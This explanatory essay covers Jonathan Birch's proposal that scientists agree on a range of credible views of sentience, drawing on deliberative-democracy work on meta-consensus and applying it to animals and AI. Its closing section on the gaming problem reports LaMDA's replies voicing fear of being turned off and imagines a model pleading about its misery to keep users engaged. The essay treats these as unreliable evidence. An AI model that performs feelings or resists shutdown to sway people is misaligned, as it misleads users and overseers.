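# Meta-consensus in Jonathan Birch's proposals for deciding about sentience

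## What meta-consensus means and where the idea comes from

Meta-consensus is agreement about which positions in a dispute are reasonable and how they relate to one another, even though people still disagree about which position is right. The political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer developed the idea in the 2000s for democratic politics. The philosopher Jonathan Birch borrowed it in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), a book about how societies should treat beings when nobody knows for certain whether those beings feel anything.

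Jonathan Birch uses "sentience" to mean the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Scientists disagree about what a being needs in order to be sentient, but people must still decide whether to boil crabs alive and how to care for patients who are unresponsive after a brain injury. Some people now also wonder whether AI systems could have experiences that matter. Birch proposes that scientists agree on a range of serious views, that experts use this range to judge which beings might be sentient, and that citizens' panels recommend precautions. He uses the word "meta-consensus" mainly for the agreement among scientists. A citizens' panel is a group of ordinary people who resemble the wider population and who hear and discuss evidence before making their recommendations. Such panels come from deliberative democracy, a school of political theory that ties the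 legitimacy of a decision to the public reasoning that precedes it.

### Between full agreement and none

Many deliberative democrats treated consensus as the ideal. Joshua Cohen argued in 1989 that an outcome is legitimate only if free and equal people could all agree to it after reasoning together. Critics such as Iris Marion Young replied that a group under pressure to agree tends to mistake the interests of its more powerful members for the common good. But the critics also wanted some limits on debate. Chantal Mouffe thought the search for a rational consensus threatened democracy, yet she ruled out positions that imply the subordination of other people. Dryzek and Niemeyer built on this point in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006). They reasoned that if even defenders of disagreement need some test of what belongs in a debate, people can agree on that test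 while still disagreeing about the positions that pass it.

Dryzek and Niemeyer also considered an older compromise, John Rawls's overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principle for different reasons drawn from their own outlooks. A Christian may support religious toleration because each person answers to God for his own beliefs, while a follower of Kant may support it because autonomy matters. They object that nearly everyone in such examples is already some kind of liberal. An overlapping consensus also requires agreement on the principle itself, which a meta-consensus does not.

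Dryzek and Niemeyer's recurring example is the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through World Heritage rainforest in the far north of Australia. Two of the groups they describe put the environment first. One wanted to close the road because it harmed the forest, while the other wanted to keep it open, believing that tourism would make more people care about the place. The groups shared a value but wanted opposite policies because their beliefs differed. People can agree on values, beliefs or preferences, and Dryzek and Niemeyer define a kind of meta-consensus for each.

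Normative meta-consensus exists when people accept one another's values as legitimate without agreeing on which should come first. One especially hard case is a dialogue on HIV and AIDS policy in Colorado, whose 60 to 70 participants included gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. Neither side changed the other's values, but they agreed in writing that prevention methods had to suit communities with a range of moral perspectives. The activists then consented to moral education in schools, and the Christians to sexually explicit material aimed at gay men, though each side still disliked what it had accepted. At the end, the mediator suggested that everyone go home because a quarrel was threatening to break out over whether being gay is a lifestyle choice.

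Epistemic meta-consensus is agreement that a disputed belief is credible, meaning that someone could reasonably hold it, and relevant to the question. For example, residents near a polluted site may report illnesses that epidemiological studies fail to confirm. If officials and residents each treat the other's evidence as credible, they can stop ridiculing one another's methods and discuss what to do under uncertainty. Birch's use of "meta-consensus" comes closest to this kind. A scientist who doubts that crabs feel pain would join the meta-consensus by accepting that the opposing view is a serious one.

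Preference meta-consensus is agreement on which options are acceptable, or on how the options relate to each other, for example that they run from most to least access for vehicles. People who agree on this may still rank the options differently.

A meta-consensus is not good in itself. Every meta-consensus leaves something out, and Dryzek and Niemeyer accept leaving out Nazi values and crackpot science. They worry more about how people come to share one. Before a deliberative poll on whether Australia should become a republic, people's preferences already lined up well along a single scale, and deliberation did not improve the fit. The researchers who ran the analysis attributed the early alignment to the issue's prominence. Dryzek and Niemeyer think it equally plausible that politicians had produced it. Monarchists and supporters of a directly elected president had together branded the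 proposal a "politician's republic", which could have led voters to sort the options from elitist to non-elitist. After deliberation, the main scale ran from republican to monarchist.

As a safeguard, they would exclude any claim that rests only on science funded or done by partisans. On climate change, this excludes both the sceptics paid by the fossil fuel industry and the work of the Worldwatch Institute, which they call alarmist. The test is crude, since a partisan can be right. They make an exception for the residents near the polluted site, who also have interests, arguing that residents start from cases of illness while companies start from profits they want to protect. An outsider may find that difference hard to establish.

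Fuerstein (2014) raises a related worry about motive in *Democratic Consensus as an Essential Byproduct*. Agreement among scientists is evidence only because each of them was trying to get the answer right. If they had trimmed their claims to present a united front, the public would have reason to doubt them. Fuerstein extends the argument to meta-consensus, which he thinks should also be a by-product of the search for well-supported beliefs. The worry applies to any scheme that asks scientists to agree on a range. If they drew up the list to keep the peace, it would reflect their wish to avoid conflict more than the evidence about sentience.

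Dryzek and Niemeyer also warn against fixing the content of a meta-consensus too tightly or too loosely. It is fixed too tightly when a theorist dictates the scale on which other people must arrange their options, or when someone admits rival scientific views but scorns lay knowledge. The point about lay knowledge is directly relevant to Birch's scheme, because scientists set the range before citizens take part.

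### Why structure matters in a vote

Agreement on how options relate to each other can determine whether a vote has a winner. Suppose three people must choose whether to ban crab fishing, license it or do nothing.

| Voter | Original ranking | Ranking after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigner | ban, licence, nothing | ban, licence, nothing |
| Official | licence, nothing, ban | licence, nothing, ban |
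| Fisher | nothing, ban, licence | nothing, licence, ban |

On the original rankings, the ban beats the licence by 2 to 1, the licence beats doing nothing by 2 to 1, and doing nothing beats the ban by 2 to 1. Every option loses to another, so whoever sets the order of the votes can pick the result. If the first vote is between the ban and the licence, the ban wins but then loses to doing nothing. If the first vote is between the licence and doing nothing, the licence wins but then loses to the ban.

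Now suppose all three voters come to see the options as running from strict to lenient, with the licence in the middle, and the fisher moves the licence above the ban. The licence now beats each of the other options by 2 to 1, even though the three voters still have different favourites.

After the change, their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has a favourite point on a shared scale and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. The fisher's original ranking wasn't single-peaked because it put both ends of the scale above the middle. Christian List, a philosopher who works on voting, points out that unanimity would remove such cycles but isn't necessary. He credits Duncan Black, who showed in 1948 that single-peaked preferences are enough. If an odd number of voters are ordered by their favourite points on the scale, the middle voter's favourite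 beats every alternative.

List calls agreement on the scale "meta-agreement", which corresponds to one form of Dryzek and Niemeyer's preference meta-consensus. Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, break his account of how deliberation helps into three steps. First, people settle on a common scale for thinking about the choice. They then agree where each option sits on it. Finally, each person picks a favourite point and ranks the remaining options by their distance from it.

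### Whether deliberation produces it

Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007), in *The Ends of Deliberation*, looked for these effects in a four-day citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track in 2000. Before and after, each of the twelve jurors sorted 42 statements about the road by how far they agreed with them, and ranked five options that ranged from sealing the road with bitumen to closing it. On the scale of vehicle access, the number of jurors with single-peaked rankings barely changed, from nine beforehand to ten afterwards.

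Other views changed more. The jurors came to see the main choice as whether or not to close the road. They also turned against two claims that they had at first treated as credible and relevant, that erosion from the road was ruining the coral reefs and that the road gave remote communities important access. The rival camps had promoted these claims in public. By the end, the jurors' concern had shifted to the development that a road would bring into the forest. The jury had begun with an epistemic meta-consensus that owed much to campaigning, and deliberation replaced it with a different one.

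Niemeyer and Dryzek also checked whether pairs of jurors who thought alike about the issue ranked the options alike. The correlation rose from −0.12, which was not significantly different from zero, to 0.75. But ordinary agreement also rose steeply. The average correlation between two jurors' rankings went from 0.13 to 0.72, and seven jurors ended with closure as their first choice, whereas at the start no option had been the first choice of more than four. It is therefore hard to say how much of the improvement came from meta-consensus, and Niemeyer and Dryzek concede that tracing its effect would take more people.

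Deliberative polls separate the two better. In a deliberative poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public, send its members balanced briefing papers, bring them together for a weekend of small-group discussion and questions to competing experts, and interview them again. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, used such polls to measure the largest share of participants whose rankings fit one common scale. This measure needs careful reading because some people will always fit. With three options, a scale rules out only the two rankings that put the middle option last, so at least two thirds of any group fit some scale if nobody ranks options as ties. The crab vote is exactly at that minimum. With five options the minimum is only two fifteenths, so the Bloomfield Track jury, where nine jurors in twelve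 fit one scale, was already highly ordered at the start.

Across the polls, deliberation brought preferences closer to single-peakedness. The effect was larger on less prominent issues, which people had presumably thought about less beforehand, and among participants who knew more by the end. Agreement on what to do did not generally increase, so the move toward single-peakedness was not just a side effect of more people supporting the same policy.

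Still, a ranking does not show the reasoning behind it. List and colleagues acknowledge that people's rankings could fit a common scale because they copied the rankings of politicians they identify with. The link with knowledge suggests that copying is not the whole explanation, but it does not show that participants had the same scale in mind, since two people can rank options in compatible ways for unrelated reasons.

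Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) made the widest comparison in *How Deliberation Happens*, which covers nineteen forums, including the Bloomfield jury. Their Deliberative Reason Index builds on the earlier comparison of pairs. Participants rate about 20 to 40 statements about an issue and rank a short list of policies. A group scores well when any two members differ over the policies about as much as they differ over the considerations behind them. The index rose in the vast majority of forums. The biggest factor was whether organisers had taken time to build the group and its habits of discussion. Without that work, participants coped less well with complex issues, and where complexity was high, planning for the forum to influence policy directly may have made their reasoning worse. This possible effect is a concern for anyone who wants to give citizens real power over questions as complex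 as sentience.

The index also measures meta-consensus only indirectly, since a shared understanding has to be inferred from the pattern of answers. All of this evidence concerns lay people discussing policy, but Birch needs scientists to agree on which theories to take seriously. The forums are at most an analogy for that kind of agreement.

### How much agreement it takes

Supporters of meta-agreement present it as easier to reach than agreement on policy and more compatible with pluralism. Ottonelli and Porello deny both claims. They argue that people must not only share a word such as "strict" but also mean the same thing by it and agree on the facts that determine how strict each option is. The fisher in the crab vote might regard a licence with endless inspections as stricter than a ban with compensation. Her original ranking (nothing, ban, licence) then runs from lenient to strict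 as she understands those words, and the cycle returns even though all three voters say they are arguing about strictness.

A shared scale also needs a respectable value at each end, because hardly anyone will defend a policy as the least fair one available. If the two ends are fairness and productivity, everyone must accept that more of one means less of the other. Ottonelli and Porello think this turns difference into opposition. It also suppresses disagreement about what political words mean, which they regard as a large part of pluralism. Agreeing on a policy can require less than agreeing on a scale. For example, feminists and liberals of several kinds have backed gender quotas in the name of equality while holding very different ideas of what equality is.

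They also object to how meta-agreement handles people whose preferences don't fit the shared scale. In an example they adapt from the economist Jonathan Aldred, someone likes very long hair and very short hair but nothing in between, so her preferences have two peaks on a scale of length. A defender of meta-agreement can say that she is really judging by something else, such as how striking the hair looks, and so never accepted length as the scale. But this defence makes a shared scale harder to reach, and nobody can tell whether people had agreed on one until they produce their rankings. Those who then break the pattern risk being called irrational when they only understood the question differently.

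Part of this objection applies only if the goal is perfect agreement. List and colleagues treat meta-agreement as a matter of degree, and cycles become less likely as more people fit a common scale, so a group can benefit even if some members see the issue differently. The rest of the objection is stronger against List's meta-agreement than against the broader idea of meta-consensus. People can accept a rival's belief as credible without a common scale or an opposed pair of values. Dryzek and Niemeyer also allow for other kinds of structure, such as the jurors' reduction of five options to two, and they would keep some meta-consensuses provisional and open to challenge. Ottonelli and Porello think this last concession is too small, because different worldviews exist side by side rather than one after another.

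Dufek (2018), in *Democracy as Intellectual Taste?*, applies the objection to an academic field, which is closer to Birch's intended use. He concluded that democratic theorists could not reach a meta-consensus about their own theories without giving up their present diversity, because they define democracy in incompatible ways and share no standard for comparing theories. Dufek means the demanding version of meta-consensus, in which scholars would arrange every theory along one dimension. Scientists who only had to say which views of sentience deserve attention would not need to do that, but they would still need to mean the same thing by "sentience" and roughly agree on how much evidence makes a view credible.

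## Setting the range of scientific views that count

Birch thinks outsiders shouldn't dismiss the science and trust a gut feeling when they hear researchers contradict one another about whether fish feel pain. Researchers who disagree about which theory is right can still agree that many other theories have no evidence behind them. Outsiders won't learn this unless researchers tell them, so Birch wants scientists to state what they do agree on.

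Birch doesn't expect scientists to settle on a single theory of sentience. Biologists have established the structure of DNA beyond reasonable doubt, but sentience is harder to study. To find out which brain processes make pain feel bad, researchers would like to compare a pain that someone feels with a similar response that nobody feels, and they have no reliable way to produce the unfelt response. Some neuroscientists therefore still believe that feelings arise directly from regions beneath the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Others believe that those regions only organise behaviour, and that a feeling begins when the cortex processes their activity.

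Dryzek and Niemeyer described epistemic meta-consensus, the kind closest to Birch's, with the parties to a political dispute in mind, including residents with no scientific training. Birch wants scientists to commit to giving rival views weight when someone has to make a grave decision. He also wants them to agree on how the views are ordered, which is closer to agreeing on a scale of policy options.

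Birch wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had yet discussed meta-consensus in relation to scientific disagreement. This overstates how little had been written on the subject, since Dryzek and Niemeyer had asked which scientific claims belong in a public debate, Fuerstein had connected the idea with agreement among scientists, and Dufek had applied it to the theories of his own field. Birch went further by naming particular scientific positions and setting a limit at each end of the acceptable range.

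### Five views of what sentience requires

Birch lists five views about which parts of the nervous system a being needs in order to be sentient. He regards each as a realistic possibility, meaning that it has enough evidence to count in grave decisions, though it may well be false.

| View | What sentience requires | Which animals could be sentient |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Brain mechanisms found only in primates | Primates, including humans |
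| R2 | The neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain | Mammals |
| R3 | The neocortex in mammals, or something that does a similar job in other animals | Mammals, birds and perhaps others |
| R4 | The midbrain, a region beneath the cortex, working with its neighbours | Vertebrates |
| R5 | The midbrain, or something that does a similar job | Vertebrates and perhaps insects, crabs and octopuses |

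The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls represents R1. He ties conscious experience to a sophisticated kind of thought that depends on the granular prefrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobe that is much larger and more elaborate in primates. Joseph LeDoux has at times seemed sympathetic to R1, but his recent work ties only the more demanding kinds of consciousness to this region and allows that a simpler kind may be widespread.

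For R2, Birch cites John Eccles, who thought that certain large neurons in the neocortex were the most likely place for the mind to act on the brain. Stanislas Dehaene's global workspace theory fits R3. In this theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once. Dehaene gives the prefrontal cortex a key role in humans but allows that different structures could do the same job in other species.

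Bjorn Merker's and Jaak Panksepp's theories both centre on the midbrain. Merker thinks sentience comes from a control system that models the animal moving through its surroundings and weighs its needs against one another. Birch considers both theories neutral between R4 and R5, because they leave open whether an animal without a vertebrate midbrain could do the same. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argue for R5 because they believe the central complex, a structure in the middle of the insect brain, builds a similar model.

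Birch thinks everyone should be able to accept that R1 to R5 all deserve serious attention, that they run from less to more inclusive, and that views outside the range face severe difficulties. A scientist could accept some of these claims without accepting the others.

The ordering of R3 and R4 is questionable, because each may include animals that the other excludes. R3 allows that octopuses could be sentient if some part of their brain functions like a cortex, whereas R4 rules out all invertebrates. R4 includes all fish, but R3 may not, since researchers are unsure how closely any part of a fish's brain resembles the neocortex in function. Birch may mean only that sentience is likely to be more widespread if R4 is true than if R3 is, but that depends on how many animals have a working substitute for the cortex, which scientists also disagree about. This problem has limited consequences,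 because he makes little use of the order when he judges particular animals.

### What the range leaves out

Birch excludes as too narrow the view that sentience requires natural language and the view that it requires a more developed prefrontal cortex than an infant has. He excludes as too broad the view that a spinal cord or hindbrain is enough by itself, and the even broader view that living tissue without nerves, such as muscle, could be sentient. His standard for excluding a view is closer to the old notion of moral certainty than to complete certainty. It requires enough confidence to set a possibility aside when lives depend on the decision.

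Evidence can exclude a theory of sentience. For example, there is strong evidence against tying sentience to the number of neurons. The cerebellum, at the back and base of the brain, contains about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cortex. Yet people born without a cerebellum, though they have trouble controlling their movements, can develop otherwise normal cognitive abilities and describe what they experience.

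Birch argues against the language requirement by pointing to aphasia, a loss of language that can follow a brain injury. People who recover from temporary aphasia can often give vivid accounts of what they experienced during it, which shows that a person can have experiences while unable to use language normally. These accounts are weaker evidence about a creature that never had language, since the patients had spoken for years before the injury. Even so, a defender of the requirement would have to explain why having once learned to speak should matter so much. Rolls himself does not insist on the requirement and allows that an inner "language of thought" might be enough.

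The range of views someone already takes seriously affects how they interpret evidence about sentience, as the case against the spinal cord shows. A rat's spinal cord can learn simple associations after researchers have disconnected it from the brain. Birch takes this to show that simple learning is poor evidence of sentience. Someone who took the wider views seriously could conclude instead that the cord might feel something. The experiment doesn't establish which conclusion is right, and Birch's is the natural one only to someone who already doubts that a spinal cord could be sentient.

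### From theories to particular beings

Once the range is set, experts can turn to particular cases. Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, recommends that they ask whether a being is "a sentience candidate, an investigation priority, or neither", rather than whether it is sentient.

A sentience candidate is a being for which the evidence meets two conditions. It must imply a realistic possibility of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore in policy decisions affecting that being, and it must be rich enough for people to identify risks to the being's welfare and design precautions. The evidence doesn't have to show that the being is probably sentient, but there must be some positive evidence, because nothing would be excluded if failing to rule sentience out were enough. Judging what would be irresponsible to ignore involves values, and *Sentience and society*, a commentary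 on the book, raises the concern that Birch takes too little account of the values already present within science.

An investigation priority falls short of this standard, but further research could plausibly make it a sentience candidate. Human activity also affects it in ways that might call for precautions if it were one.

A brain-dead patient is neither, because all five views require a functioning brain for sentience, even if the heart keeps beating for a time and the spinal cord still works. This is why doctors may legally remove organs from registered donors who are brain dead. When families challenge the withdrawal of life support in court, the serious disputes are about whether the doctors diagnosed brain death correctly, and courts do not take seriously the argument that the rest of the body might feel something.

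A crab is a harder case. R1, R2 and R4 imply that it cannot be sentient, but R3 and R5 allow substitutes for vertebrate brain regions. Because R3 and R5 are both realistic possibilities, Birch thinks experts must look at the crab in detail, even though a majority of the five views rule out its sentience. A single view within the range would be enough to require this.

A detailed look at crabs and their relatives covers both their behaviour and the structure of their brains. Hermit crabs trade off the strength of an electric shock against the quality of the shell they would lose by fleeing. In a maze with light and dark arms, crayfish stressed with electric fields avoided the light arms, but a human anti-anxiety drug made them willing to explore again. The robber crab's brain has two regions for combining information from different senses, each with about 250,000 neurons. Birch thinks this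 evidence is enough to make crabs, lobsters and crayfish sentience candidates, though it doesn't prove that they feel anything.

Birch puts the whiteleg shrimp, which people farm in huge numbers, among the investigation priorities. Researchers have barely studied sentience in its suborder, and the relevant brain regions are so small that they may no longer do much. British law treats it the same as other decapods, the group that includes crabs and shrimps. Birch led the review that the government commissioned before the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 became law. His team had to recommend a single boundary for the law's coverage, and they advised including all decapods, partly because officials would struggle with a law that covered some shrimps and not others.

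Birch's proposal about insects shows how many candidate species a single inclusive view can add. There is good evidence of working memory and flexible learning in bees, but researchers have never tested most insect species for such abilities. Birch nevertheless proposes that all adult insects are candidates, because all have a central complex. He thinks consistency requires this, because researchers know very little about the behaviour of sharks and lampreys, yet he accepts them as candidates largely because they share the midbrain structures of other vertebrates. Including all adult insects multiplies the number of candidate species by at least twenty. It depends on R5 and on Barron and Klein's comparison between insect and vertebrate brains, which many scientists doubt. Birch accepts that someone could instead use consistency to demote sharks and lampreys to investigation priorities, and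 that different expert panels could easily disagree.

Birch treats the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has fewer than 400 neurons, only as an investigation priority. The worm will cross a surface that dries it out to reach an attractive smell, but only when it is hungry enough. The philosopher Liz Irvine has argued that it meets many of the criteria for pain that Birch's team used for crabs. Birch replies that the worm isn't weighing the smell against the danger. Researchers have traced the circuit, and hunger most likely just turns down the neuron that detects the threat, through a single connection. A crab, by contrast, seems to need some internal representation of how good its shell is.

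This reply creates a difficulty for animals that Birch does accept. Brembs, a neurobiologist, describes something similar in courting fruit flies, where rising dopamine activity gradually suppresses the neurons that detect threats. A male that keeps courting despite danger may look as if he has weighed the risk when his brain has only become less responsive to the threat. Brembs warns that neurobiologists could explain away every behavioural criterion in this way as they discover more circuits. Birch's case for fruit flies would survive the loss of this evidence because it also draws on other evidence, including experiments on learning and attention. But he needs to say which mechanisms are too simple to count, or an animal could lose its standing just because scientists had found out how its brain works.

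### Whether scientists accept the range

Birch thinks a meta-consensus on sentience exists, but he calls his list "proposed", and he argues mostly about what everyone "should be able to" accept. He reports no survey. Officials could tell the public that researchers agree on the range only if scientists do accept the list, and an argument that they ought to accept it doesn't show that they do.

Birch's best evidence of actual agreement comes from brain death, where doctors and courts already act as though wider views don't count. This supports one outer boundary, but it doesn't show whether a scientist who holds R2 takes R5 seriously, or vice versa.

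In the dispute over whether fish feel pain, Brian Key, who seems to hold a version of R2, has asserted that they do not because they lack a neocortex. Lynne Sneddon and colleagues have described pain in fish as demonstrated beyond reasonable doubt and accused sceptics of "sentience denial". Birch criticises both sides for overconfidence. If his description of the dispute is right, the people in it had not reached the meta-consensus that he thinks is available to them.

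Sneddon has since received the book more warmly. In a 2026 commentary, Briffa and Sneddon found that it makes a compelling case for further research, despite unresolved conceptual problems. They discuss how to define sentience and make it measurable. Scientists who hadn't settled these questions could all endorse Birch's list while meaning different things by it.

They may also interpret the same results differently. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (2025) reviews standard laboratory tests of abilities such as working memory and attention. These tests have produced strong evidence of conscious processing in mammals and birds, but mixed or limited results in reptiles, amphibians, fish and insects. A defender of R2 could take this as support. However, the tests often require long training and may not suit an animal's natural behaviour, so a poor score may reflect the test's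 design more than the animal's abilities.

The nearest thing to a collective statement is the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which Birch helped to organise in 2024. Its signatories hold that there is strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. *Why is animal consciousness controversial?* (Birch, 2024) reports that it had 290 signatories by July of that year. That is good evidence that many researchers take the inclusive end of the range seriously, but it doesn't show how common that opinion is, because people who disagreed could decline to sign. Researchers could also sign the Declaration while thinking that R1 and R2 were refuted long ago. A better test would be to ask a broad sample of scientists, including sceptics about fish, which views other than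 their own should influence policy.

Even the Declaration's organisers differ on what to assume by default. Sebo (2026), who organised it with Birch, considers several defaults in *Everything and nothing is conscious*, including that all living beings are conscious and that all beings of any kind are. He thinks that different defaults suit different purposes, but that assuming consciousness may often be best for both science and ethics. Birch requires positive evidence first, so the two could agree on every experiment and still disagree about the burden of proof.

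### Whether the range can be neutral

Birch expects objections from biopsychists, who believe that all living things are conscious or sentient. He replies that they can accept the range without giving up their belief. They need only admit that it is speculative for now and hope that new evidence will widen the range later.

Birch makes a similar offer to materialists who suspect that "sentience" covers several different processes, such as attention, working memory and the monitoring of one's own mental states. He invites them to use the word for now as shorthand for the whole family, but admits that they will eventually have to decide which of these processes matters ethically. If a crab has working memory but cannot monitor its own mental states, that decision would settle how people ought to treat it.

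Birch's reply to biopsychists is harder to defend. In *What if all animals are sentient?*, Reber answered an earlier version of Birch's precautionary approach by appealing to his own cellular model of consciousness, on which every animal is sentient. Someone who holds such a view may not agree that it is speculative.

Lakhany, a philosopher at San José State University, turns this into a dilemma in *Walking the Tightrope* (2026). Birch includes biopsychism in the "zone of reasonable disagreement", his name for all the scientific, metaphysical and ethical positions on sentience that a reasonable person may hold. Yet he excludes plants and single-celled organisms as sentience candidates because he requires evidence that biopsychists consider irrelevant. If life itself is enough for consciousness, it doesn't matter that a plant has no brain. If Birch dropped the requirement, every living thing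 would become a candidate and the framework would no longer guide anyone. Lakhany argues that by keeping it, Birch makes the kind of theoretical commitment that the framework was supposed to avoid.

Birch can answer that the zone and the range have different purposes, since a reasonable person may believe something in a seminar that a court should ignore. That resolves the apparent contradiction but doesn't answer Lakhany's main point, which is that it is hard to say what evidence for biopsychism would look like. If no observation could support it, biopsychists who agree to wait for new evidence will never get any.

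The requirement that evidence be rich enough to design precautions gives Birch a better defence. Even if plants have feelings, nobody knows what would make them feel better or worse, so an official would have nothing to act on. A biopsychist could accept this reason for leaving plants out without conceding that biopsychism is speculative. The defence works less well for the nematode worm, because researchers know what it approaches and avoids. A follower of Reber could reasonably ask for precautions to protect it now. Birch would want more research first, but he also favours some provisional protection for investigation priorities, so the two would disagree less in practice.

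Lakhany's paper and Daniel West's *Navigating the edge of sentience without a scientific meta-consensus* are two of 21 commentaries on Birch's précis in the journal *Animal Sentience*. By 1 December 2026 the journal had listed no reply from Birch.

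## Applying the range to AI systems

Birch's five views all refer to parts of the brain, and a computer has no midbrain or neocortex. R3 and R5 allow a substitute that does a similar job, but Birch wrote them with birds, insects and octopuses in mind. Whether a computer program could be such a substitute is unclear under either view. A scientist could therefore accept the whole list and still not know which claims about AI to take seriously.

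Birch relies on large-scale computational functionalism, the view that the right high-level pattern of information processing is enough for consciousness, whatever it runs on. If this is true, a machine without neurons could be conscious. Birch treats the view as a realistic possibility, as he reports consciousness scientists generally do, but he doesn't claim that it is true. To be sentient in his sense, a conscious machine would also have to have experiences that feel good or bad.

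Birch doesn't use the word "meta-consensus" in his three chapters on AI. He returns to it only in the book's closing pages, where he gives general advice to look for points of consensus and meta-consensus. He sets out five rival views for animals, with a limit at each end, but offers no comparable list for AI.

In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) ask why Birch dismisses biopsychism as speculative when he credits theories that locate sentience in the midbrain. The question is even harder to answer when biopsychism is compared with computational functionalism. Researchers test theories of consciousness on people and other animals, so even a perfect result would show only that a pattern of processing is enough for consciousness in a living brain. Birch's reason for putting AI ahead of plants is partly practical. Biologists understand the inner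 workings of plants and single cells fairly well and don't expect them to change, while AI changes quickly and its makers understand it poorly. These differences are a good reason to study AI first, but they aren't evidence for functionalism.

### Three routes to an artificial candidate

Birch describes three ways engineers might create a sentience candidate without building anything especially intelligent. One is to copy an animal's brain in software, neuron by neuron. The OpenWorm project has been trying since 2011 to do this for the nematode worm *C. elegans*, using a map of the connections between its 302 neurons. In 2014 its members put an early version into a Lego robot, which stopped moving forward when something stimulated its "nose", although nobody had programmed that response. A full copy has proved much harder, because the map doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another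 or how experience changes the connections. Some of the worm's steering also happens inside a single neuron, which combines the position of the head with the strength of a smell.

A perfect copy of the worm would not be a candidate, because the worm is only an investigation priority. But Birch thinks a copy of an insect, zebrafish or mouse brain would be a candidate if it reproduced the behaviour that made the original animal one. A scientist who accepts this must take seriously the idea that copying everything needed for the behaviour also copies the sentience. This is a smaller step than accepting large-scale functionalism, because the copy keeps much of the brain's fine detail.

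Some critics think even this step is too large. Evers, in *To understand sentience in AI first understand it in animals*, a reply to an article by Birch and Kristin Andrews, objects that Birch and Andrews pay too little attention to the change from carbon to silicon. Wiese (2024) gives a reason why hardware might matter even if the right neural computation is enough for consciousness. In a brain, neurons act on one another directly. A conventional computer keeps its memory separate from its processor, so one simulated neuron affects another only when the processor fetches numbers and writes new ones back. Wiese argues that this difference in causal flow could separate a system that simulates consciousness from one that replicates it. He allows that a different kind of machine could have the right causal flow.

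Researchers could also evolve artificial animals by letting virtual creatures compete and reproduce over many generations. One simulation that Birch cites gave each virtual robot a network of 410 artificial neurons, but the connections stayed fixed during its lifetime, so no individual could learn. Birch imagines a simulation in which creatures with brains as complex as a fruit fly's (about 100,000 neurons and 100 million connections) evolve for thousands of generations and begin to tend their wounds and avoid places where they were hurt. He would regard them as sentience candidates, since they would behave this way without ever having encountered an insect to imitate.

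To agree, a scientist must accept that such behaviour is evidence of sentience in a program as well as in an animal. Hansen and Olesen (2026), in *Self-maintenance and the evidence for artificial sentience*, doubt that it is equally good evidence in both. Researchers identified these markers in living systems, where some of them help the organism maintain itself. A fly that tends a wound helps keep itself alive, whereas a virtual fly exists for as long as the computer runs its code. Hansen and Olesen think this difference makes life relevant to judging the evidence but does not make it a requirement for sentience. The distinction may not always exclude machines, since Schwitzgebel, in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, describes an AI system that would maintain and construct itself in a minimal way.

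The remaining route is to build the simplest machine that satisfies a theory of consciousness. In global workspace theory, systems for sensing, movement, memory and evaluation compete to put information into a central workspace, which broadcasts it back to them and to other systems. Researchers at the company Araya argued that the Perceiver, a design DeepMind published in 2021, already worked this way. A working group that Patrick Butlin and Robert Long assembled in 2022, which included Birch, was sceptical. The Perceiver's input modules lacked the specialised roles that the theory describes, and its workspace sent each output to one selected module instead of broadcasting it. But the group found "no obvious technical barriers" to building a minimal workspace on purpose.

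The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's theory, perceptual reality monitoring, looks even easier to satisfy. It requires one system to sort another's sensory signals into noise, internally generated images and reliable information about the world. Lau drew on a kind of AI in which one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. He accepts that very simple programs might be conscious. However, he also requires the sorting to guide a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and philosophers disagree about what a machine would need to have those.

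For either machine to count, a scientist must take seriously both large-scale functionalism and the particular theory. Scientists must also agree on what the theory requires. The working group treated the Perceiver's lack of specialised modules as evidence against it, but a researcher interviewed in Asterisk's *Are AIs People?* leaves the kind and number of input modules out of the conditions, suspecting that including them would be anthropomorphic. The same machine could therefore satisfy only one of these versions of the theory.

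Birch finds it hard to believe that such simple machines could be sentience candidates. He admits that someone might treat this as a reason to reject functionalism, or at least the current theories. His definition of a candidate creates another difficulty, because it requires evidence rich enough for people to design precautions. A copied mouse brain would probably qualify, since people know a good deal about what hurts a mouse, but nobody knows what would harm a bare workspace. Adding a part that evaluates things as good or bad, as Birch suggests for Lau's theory, would at least give designers somewhere to start looking for possible harms.

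### The gaming problem

Public debate about AI sentience has mostly focused on language models. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's model LaMDA was sentient after its replies to him described a fear of being turned off. Google called his claims unfounded and fired him for violating its employment and data security policies.

A language model learns to continue text from an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings that other people found believable. It could therefore produce a convincing description of fear whether or not it felt any. Birch calls this the gaming problem. A system games a test of sentience when it reproduces the signs people look for without having the capacity behind them. It needn't intend to deceive anyone. For example, engineers at Imperial College London built robotic patients whose faces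 show pain when trainee doctors press too hard. The machine only converts pressure into an expression, but a visitor might still be horrified.

Scientists who study animals deal with unreliable signs by collecting many different ones. A crab has no information about what people find convincing, so sentience can be the best explanation when several signs occur together. Collecting more signs helps much less with a language model, because its training text contains information about all of them. Birch imagines asking a model for a soldering iron advertisement and getting a plea to recognise its misery instead. He would count this as weak evidence, but he would still suspect that a hidden instruction had prompted the plea or that it served a goal such as keeping users engaged. A denial is no more informative, since AI companies have instructed their models to describe themselves as non-sentient.

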